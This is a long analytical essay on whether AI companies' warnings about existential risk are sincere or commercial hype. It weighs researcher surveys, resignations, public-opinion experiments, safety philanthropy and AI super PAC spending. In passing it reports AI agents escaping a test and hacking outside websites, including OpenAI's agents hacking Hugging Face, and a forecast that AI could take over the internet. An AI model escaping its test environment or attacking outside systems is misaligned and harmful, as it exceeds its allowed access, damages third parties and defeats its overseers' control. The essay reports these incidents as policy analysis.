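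A survey of academics alone can't show whether they worry as much as company staff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers a rough comparison. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", people working in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. If anything, industry staff were less worried than academics, which doesn't fit the claim that the warnings are hype. But the sample included fewer than twenty industry staff, and they may not have worked for a frontier company.

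Field also found more disagreement than readers would expect from Alexander's summary. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves work. One respondent thought the real problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to the distraction claim.

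Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. For example, 63% had little or no knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who find the idea implausible have little reason to read about it. When Field gave participants short texts to read, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, their opinions barely changed.

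Some of the scepticism rested on a forecast that now looks wrong. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Since then AI has gone from chatbots to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is hard to explain as advertising, though it is an opinion about policy and can't be compared directly with a probability of extinction.

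Alexander also cites the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, is the only one of the three who runs an AI company, and it is worth $3 billion.

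Many experts with nothing to sell are worried, which refutes the idea that companies made the fear up. Alexander's stronger claim, that outsiders worry just as much as insiders, may be right but needs a better comparison of the two groups. Some critics reply that the outsiders depend on donors who share the fear, but that is a separate accusation.

### What Amodei and Altman said before they had companies

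Alexander's best evidence concerns Dario Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, and others interested in AI safety. The transcript runs to 62 pages. OpenAI did not exist yet, Anthropic would not be founded for more than seven years, and according to Alexander, Amodei did not work in technology. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

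Amodei held to this view inside OpenAI, where it was unpopular. In July 2017 he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that the company's safety team then consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley showed executives a plan to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, possibly through a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. The argument was internal, so neither man was trying to impress customers, and Brockman, who wanted to raise money, apparently saw no commercial use for the warning.

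The same story makes it harder to generalise from Amodei to the rest of the industry. By November 2026 Brockman was calling for limits on AI himself. He may have changed his mind as the systems improved, but if Hedley remembers correctly, nobody can defend Brockman's sincerity by pointing to what he said in 2017.

An early, general fear of AI also isn't evidence that every later warning is right. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". That prediction is about particular systems and a specific period, and he couldn't have made it in 2013. Someone can believe for thirteen years that AI is dangerous and still exaggerate how soon the danger will arrive, or time a warning to suit their own interests. Outsiders would need access to the models to check the prediction.

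### How a sincere belief can serve a company

A leader who truly believes that AI could end the world may conclude that his company should build it first. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* says Amodei argues that a company with strong safeguards should reach the most powerful AI before its more reckless rivals do. This argument gives investors a reason to fund Anthropic, which raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion.

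Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger seriously but has criticised this reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to another of Alexander's posts. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the position that anyone who thinks their AI company is reckless should leave at once and warn the world. Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies move as fast as they can, gain a lead, and use that lead to make their AI safe before they release it. Buterin thinks this plan is in practice the same as openly wanting to dominate, because under both, the people who consider themselves the good guys are supposed to accelerate. If he is right, sincerity does not prevent self-serving conduct and may even make it easier to justify.

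Safety research can also be commercially useful in a more ordinary way. An essay in Reboot argues that the field has been solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for" more than the problem of human extinction. Research that makes a model follow instructions reliably may reduce the chance of losing control of it, and certainly makes it easier to sell. Researchers can sincerely want to reduce that risk while their company funds the work because it helps sell the model.

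It's hard to tell from Anthropic's conduct whether Amodei believes his warnings. The journalist Judd Legum called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own work (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. A critic can say that someone who feared catastrophe would have stopped. Amodei can answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. That answer is consistent with his stated beliefs, so Anthropic's decision to keep building doesn't count for or against his sincerity. OpenAI's pause in training that summer is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up time in a race.

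### What danger is worth to investors and what it costs with the public

Alexander's third argument, that the plot would be stupid, depends on the audience. Axios wrote that talk of danger suggests only a few companies can build AI safely, an effective message for fundraising but a frightening one for consumers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the warnings as "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence", along with some ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives attribute the warnings to genuine concern.

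The public response has been bad for the industry. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters found that only 26% viewed AI positively, which made it less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Several AI chief executives told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. This is useful evidence because they spoke off the record and treated public fear as a threat to their business. David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of profiting from fear, also complained that the chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

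Nobody has worked out whether the warnings raise an AI company's value by more than they add to its expected losses from regulation. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November. Suppose talk of danger raises that value by 1%, or $17.5 billion, but also makes a law that would halve the company's value more likely. If the added chance is one percentage point, the expected loss is $8.75 billion, and the company still comes out ahead. If it is five points, the expected loss is nearly $44 billion, which is more than the gain. Alexander is probably right that the plot would be a poor gamble, especially since most of the public already favours strict rules, but calling it "incredibly dumb" assumes numbers like those in the five-point case.

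The successful share sale doesn't show whether the warnings are hype. They evidently didn't scare investors off, but the company's revenue was also growing very fast. By late 2026 a company that wanted to look powerful had better ways to do it than warning that its technology was dangerous. It could point to proofs of famous theorems, which impress investors without giving anyone a reason to regulate. The hype claim was more plausible in 2023, when the best models were chatbots and their makers had to persuade people that much more was coming.

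### The timing of the warnings

If the warnings are marketing, they should cluster around model launches and fundraising. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, only four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and it seems more likely that he was responding to Coxon than timing the call to help the company. A suspicious reader could still object that the release of Fable 5.2 followed about eight weeks later and the share sale ten weeks later. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, called Amodei and Altman "the latest" to urge caution. Protesters had marched through San Francisco in July to demand an end to the AI race.

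Companies still choose how to respond to such events. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried accused them of exploiting Coxon's resignation, but a company can exploit an event and still believe its own warnings. Amodei published his most detailed demands, including a government power to stop training runs, on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. If he had thought the demands would excite investors, he would have published them before the sale. Less flatteringly, he might have waited because he thought they would alarm investors, though his essays in June and September had already called for strict regulation.

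Dates like these are weak evidence because launches have become so frequent. If a company has a launch every two months, every day is within about a month of one, so nearly every warning will look well timed. A fair test would check whether all of a company's warnings over several years were more frequent just before launches and funding rounds than at other times. No one seems to have done this. A company that sells shares also has a legal reason to talk about danger, since investors can sue if its prospectus leaves out a serious risk.

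### Resignations and private fears

People who give up money over a belief probably hold it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He started a nonprofit to warn about AI, which he thinks has about an 80% chance of killing everyone. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned about ten weeks before the share sale, when most employees had a strong reason to stay. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up equity worth millions.

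Both sums are uncertain, since Alexander says only that Kokotajlo's refusal "could have" cost him the money and that Coxon "likely" lost his. What each man expected to lose is better evidence of his sincerity than what he finally lost. They may also have expected to gain something, since a well-known dissenter can find an audience, a nonprofit job and donations, though few nonprofit jobs pay as well as one at a frontier company about to sell shares.

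The departures of Kokotajlo and Coxon are evidence that some insiders are sincere, but they reveal less about the people who stayed. An executive who repeats their warning and keeps his shares hasn't made the same sacrifice. Workers who leave because they are bored or unconvinced rarely make the news, so the well-known resignations make the average employee seem more worried than they are. Coxon did give evidence about his former bosses. In a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was attacking the companies and had no obvious reason to defend their honesty.

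Paul Christiano's career is a different kind of evidence, because his employers have had quite different interests and no single one of them can explain his opinion of the risk. He worked on safety at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, and later joined the US government's AI evaluation centre. He has put the odds of doom at 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level, and in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

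Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, which would mean giving up the revenue from selling them. If the warnings were hype, employees should be calmer in private than their leaders are in public, but these employees were not.

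Axios's report is limited evidence because its sources may not be typical of the staff, and those who own shares have an interest in what readers conclude. The article also said that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, a claim that could appeal to investors. It can be hard to tell an honest fear from a boast here, because both describe a model as powerful. The companies' replies, however, do little to promote them. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

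### Experiments on public concern

Even if the people giving the warnings are completely sincere, the warnings could still distract from AI's present risks. In a 2023 editorial, Nature's editors asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial's complaint about "fearmongering narratives". The editors assumed that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other.

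In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts, each group on a different topic: AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

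Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious each would be. The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed.

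| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven changes is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects at the usual 5% standard, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. That fall is the only result that favors the distraction claim. The others show no effect or a slight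 spread of worry from one kind of harm to the other. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments took place two years before the warnings of September 2026 and measured reactions to a handful of headlines only once. Months of coverage might have a different effect. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two dangers, since they could give both the highest score.

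Extinction may not hold people's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to communicate about AI, found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp, and they were more concerned when they read about jobs, relationships and mental health. Warnings about extinction would therefore be a poor way for a company to divert the public from those subjects.

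### Lawmakers' time, funding and military AI

Unlike the participants, lawmakers and funders have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which the Zurich experiments did not test. The review also cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented social and environmental harms.

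There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, found the distraction argument "largely unsupported", because attention to present harms had not fallen as talk of extinction grew and in some cases had risen. This counts against a simple version of the argument, but a more careful critic would say that present harms would have received even more attention after ChatGPT made AI a major political subject if extinction had not taken some of it. Testing that would require comparing hearings, bills and grants with an estimate of what they would have been without the talk of extinction.

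Company lobbying gives some support to the claim that warnings about remote dangers distract from near ones. OpenAI sought leniency for its existing models in Europe and later proposed strict control of a future superintelligence. A company that wanted to talk about remote dangers and avoid rules on near ones would behave this way. But lawmakers addressed both kinds of danger together in the EU's AI Act, which regulates discriminatory uses of AI as well as the largest models.

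Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, made the most pointed version of the objection, about military AI that already kills people. In the report ABC News carried, she also named data centres' environmental effects, hacking incidents and mass surveillance as subjects less comfortable for Silicon Valley than unproven threats. Hoes and Gilardi discuss harms including bias, misinformation and lost jobs, but not weapons, so their results don't answer her objection.

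Part of her list fits the accusation poorly. When AI agents escape from a test and hack outside websites, they do real damage now and also provide evidence for the warnings about loss of control, so people who worry about extinction have good reason to discuss it. The accusation fits military use better, because none of the four dangers in Amodei's plan for compulsory testing concerns what a government's own armed forces do with a model. Some companies promote that use. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, has argued that AI's support for the military is what justifies the disruption it will cause at home. Amodei may have left military use out because testing models before release is an awkward way to regulate an army, not because he wanted to avoid the subject. Lawmakers who adopted his plan would still need a separate law for military AI.

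## Who pays for AI safety work, and who pays its critics?

The elite network claim is easier to check than a claim about motives, because grants, salaries and campaign donations leave records. The claim is partly true, since a few donors pay for a great deal of AI safety work, though even fewer pay for the main election campaign against AI rules.

### The largest donor

The biggest known donor to AI safety work outside the AI companies is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, more than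 in all of 2025.

David Sacks described what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" as a $1 billion plot. One funder now expects to commit that much in a single year, but it has openly announced the figure on its website and invited applications.

Some of the grants are large enough to create or transform an organisation. Resolution, a new group led by Geoffrey Irving that works on making AI systems do what people intend, received $160 million. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Decisions are also quick. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Speed makes sense for a donor who thinks dangerous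 AI may be a few years away, but it leaves fewer people to object when a grant rests on a doubtful assumption.

There seems to be no sound estimate of Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety funding. The total would have to include private gifts and the companies' own safety teams, whose costs outsiders can't easily see. A single organisation's dependence on one funder is easier to establish. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises Washington on AI, received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which was almost all of its funding.

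### The fellows in Washington

Those CSET figures come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation published in October 2023. Its main finding was that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon, a nonprofit, the year before. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme with Josh Hawley, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

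American law lets nonprofits pay for such staff, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science does it too. Critics objected to the funder's interests. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that the AI industry was placing its own people where they might write AI laws, and that fellows should avoid subjects in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to hide who was paying. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that donor-funded experts would help introduce licences that entrenched the largest companies.

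Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He argued that Congress needs technical staff so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. But Politico had found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, its first funder.

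A funder can also shape a programme through the choice of subjects, without screening anyone's opinions. Most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology and only one worked on space, according to a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. AI and engineered disease were the two catastrophes that worried Open Philanthropy most, so the choice of subjects reflected its priorities.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not show that any of them changed a bill. The Senate offices that answered said senators made their own decisions, although Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The word "covertly" was too strong for the fellowships, since Politico had found many of the placements on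 Horizon's own website.

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. That month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a separate group, to study risks from advanced AI. A RAND spokesman said the draft was not final and that no funder could influence RAND's conclusions. The timing proves little, because Alstott had probably begun work on such a detailed plan before the grant arrived. Still, the public could not consider the author's interests while his name was off the document.

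The Washington Examiner later renewed the accusation from the right in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article noted that effective altruists and national security hawks tend to agree on restricting chip exports to China. When two groups want the same policy for different reasons, its adoption is poor evidence that either group influenced the decision.

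### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The donors have had financial and personal ties to the AI companies for years. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and a year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. When Politico investigated, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had just joined the five-member trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

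Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and gave it no shares. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts of interest and called him "financially disinterested".

None of these assurances requires people with ties to Anthropic to recuse themselves from decisions that affect it. A grantmaker whose spouse helps run an AI company may find it hard to fund that company's harshest critics even if he owns no shares himself. Moskovitz's pledge removes the prospect of personal profit, but his philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

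This problem could grow. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donors, and Anthropic's staff, whose shares began trading in November, are an obvious source. If they become major funders, the funding of researchers outside the companies could depend on the share price of a company those researchers are supposed to judge.

In 2023, though, members of the network disagreed about policy. Donor-funded experts were proposing licences, which Anthropic should also have wanted if the network had been following a joint plan. But Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that June that he opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners". Anthropic has since moved much closer to those experts by asking for the government to have the power to block models. A critic could say that the network took three years to agree, but Anthropic could also have changed its mind as its models improved.

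### Three households and a super PAC

Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that people paid to promote fear of AI were probably "bootleggers". He is himself one of the biggest political donors on the other side. He, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are the main backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported when the network launched that it would align itself with Sacks.

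The network raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker built on election filings. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. These three households supplied about 93% of the money, so the network is roughly as dependent on a few donors as CSET was on one.

Anthropic funds the opposition. In February 2026 it announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to Public First, a rival network of super PACs that supports stronger safeguards. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI money in politics, reports that the company's gifts had reached $40 million by November. Amodei and five of his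 researchers gave the super PACs another $3.2 million of their own money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Amodei and other staff |
| Spending in election filings | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, up to 22 October |
| Spending on Alex Bores, candidate for Congress in New York | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million in support |
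| Linked nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The right-hand column's spending figures are from Citation Needed's *Public First* and miss the last days of the campaign.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker with filings up to 6 November, counted $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. The trackers differ most on Leading the Future, and late filings probably explain only part of the difference. By either count, Leading the Future spent less than its opponents combined. Those opponents aren't a single network. They include the groups with Anthropic's money and Guardrails Alliance, which draws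 on tech workers and teachers' unions.

### Money without names

Filings leave out much of the money on both sides. According to NOTUS, a nonprofit that runs advertisements praising or criticising a candidate's record on AI only has to report how much it raised in total, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for". In April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than the tracker found in filings by Leading the Future's super PACs. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may have gone to Build American AI.

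Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed giving $20 million of that, and the group does not have to name its other donors.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic told Public First Action not to spend Anthropic's money on elections. The condition has limited effect, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the same analysis as finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

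Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen, Horowitz and others to super PACs and nonprofits with undisclosed donors. It argued that such sums drown out everyone else, whichever policy the donors support.

### What the election money bought

Neither network gained much from the race it spent the most on. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in June even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Gage reported that the Democrats Public First backed won and most of its Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in that election, so the candidates' party may explain the November results better than the spending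 does.

A group with enough money can silence candidates without spending it, so counting wins may be the wrong test of its influence. White (2026) argued in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it. That industry's super PAC was the model for Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began donating because he feared politicians would not dare to speak about AI.

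Employees do not always follow their company's leaders. Curi reported that an OpenAI researcher was among the donors to candidates who favour regulation. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

### How concentrated funding shapes a field

Donors can change the apparent balance of expert opinion by funding people who already hold a particular view. Suppose a quarter of qualified analysts consider extinction from AI a serious risk, and grants make each of them three times as likely as a sceptic to work on AI policy full time. Half of the full-time analysts will then hold that view, even if no donor has changed anyone's mind or told anyone what to write. The effect can last if these analysts stay in the field. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, found that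 every fellow who had completed the institute's programme had stayed in policy or public service.

The number of worried experts at donor-funded institutes is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The surveys of authors at AI conferences are better evidence, because such donors probably never paid most of those researchers. Funding also affects which questions go unanswered. A donor who fears extinction has little reason to fund the missing research on whether such fears leave lawmakers less time for other harms. Andreessen and Moskovitz are equally able to fund it.

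None of this makes a particular finding false. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Someone with a different funder can check his account against the computer logs. A forecast that AI will probably escape human control is much harder to check, so readers have more reason to ask who paid for it.

### Influence or coordination

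The super PACs coordinate openly with their own affiliates. Leading the Future sent $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First also has an arm for each party. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 video campaigns and found that they praised one candidate for fighting MAGA, Trump's movement, and another for being a "MAGA warrior".

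There is no comparable evidence that donors direct what safety researchers conclude, and the researchers disagree in public about what to do. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, described a clash between advocates who want developers to stop advancing AI and others who want the most responsible developer to stay ahead. Their employer, the Center for AI Safety, received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. A plot to help Anthropic would need its members to agree on the second position. But donors could still influence researchers who disagree about strategy, since both groups accept that AI could be catastrophic.

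To prove coordination, an accuser would need evidence such as a grant agreement that required a particular conclusion, messages in which a donor dictated a grantee's position, or a pattern of donors dropping researchers who published unwelcome results. The case would also be stronger if grantees regularly sided with Anthropic when its commercial interests conflicted with their stated concern for safety.

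Influence can exist without any of that, and researchers could measure it. They could compare the bills and hearings of congressional offices that hosted Horizon fellows with those of offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one. A comparison with all other offices would mislead, because a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to want a fellow who knows about it.

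## Why does the suspicion persist?

Some of the people who warn about AI gave up money to do so, and others gave the same warnings before they had a company. Many listeners still don't believe them, and this can be reasonable, because a warning carries little information when the speaker gains by giving it, even if the speaker is honest.

### How much a company's warning is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous, and then the company building it says that it is. The listener assumes the company would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 80% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract investors. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger is now

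(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33%

The warning has raised the estimate by only three points. If the same warning came from someone who would give it only 20% of the time when there was no danger, the estimate would rise to 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 66%. Both speakers are equally likely to warn of a real danger, so the difference comes from how often each would raise a false alarm.

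In this example, the company's silence would be more informative than its warning. If a company that profits from warnings gave none, the listener's estimate would fall from 30% to about 18%. Ten such warnings would raise the estimate to 58% if each company had decided independently. But companies that want money from the same investors have the same reason to warn, and once the listener has allowed for that reason, the tenth warning adds almost nothing.

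Companies may well raise more false alarms than other speakers. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a paper on measuring what organisations say about AI, suggests that businesses under competitive pressure may amplify public concern to look like leaders on safety. Academics and nonprofits depend on seeming authentic, so exaggeration could harm them more. People who accept the elite network claim would dispute this about nonprofits, since a campaigner's grant may also depend on the danger. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that itself campaigns about advanced AI, the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at nonprofits. One in five trusted nobody, so no speaker's warning could do much to persuade them.

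### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In a 1966 study of this kind of discounting, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the powers of the courts, attributed either to a criminal or to a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded few readers when he argued for weaker courts. He was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement because he had nothing to gain from it, according to a textbook chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly.

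A 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken helps explain why the suspicion persists. Wood described it in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read about a town whose main employer could change its waste disposal either at once, at financial risk, or gradually, perhaps ruining a river. They then read a pro-environment speech by a lawyer running for mayor. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

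The speech persuaded people less when they could attribute it to the speaker's past or his audience. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere. Wood calls this a reporting bias, in which the speaker may not be saying what he believes. When his past explained the speech, participants thought he was sincere but still gave his position less weight, because they suspected a knowledge bias, in which the speaker believes what he says but has a slanted view of the facts.

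People who defend the warnings usually offer evidence that those giving them believe what they say. Jacob Coxon's resignation, for example, suggests that he meant what he wrote, which counts against the hype claim. But he had spent three years at companies where many colleagues shared his fear, so a sceptic can accept that he was sincere and still doubt his judgement. The elite network claim often takes the form of this doubt, which only evidence about the AI systems themselves can answer.

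The experiments also differ from the AI case because everyone knows that a criminal would prefer weak courts, but people disagree about what an AI company gains by warning. The same warning can therefore make a listener more trusting if they think it will frighten customers, or more suspicious if they think it will attract investors.

### Experiments on AI messages

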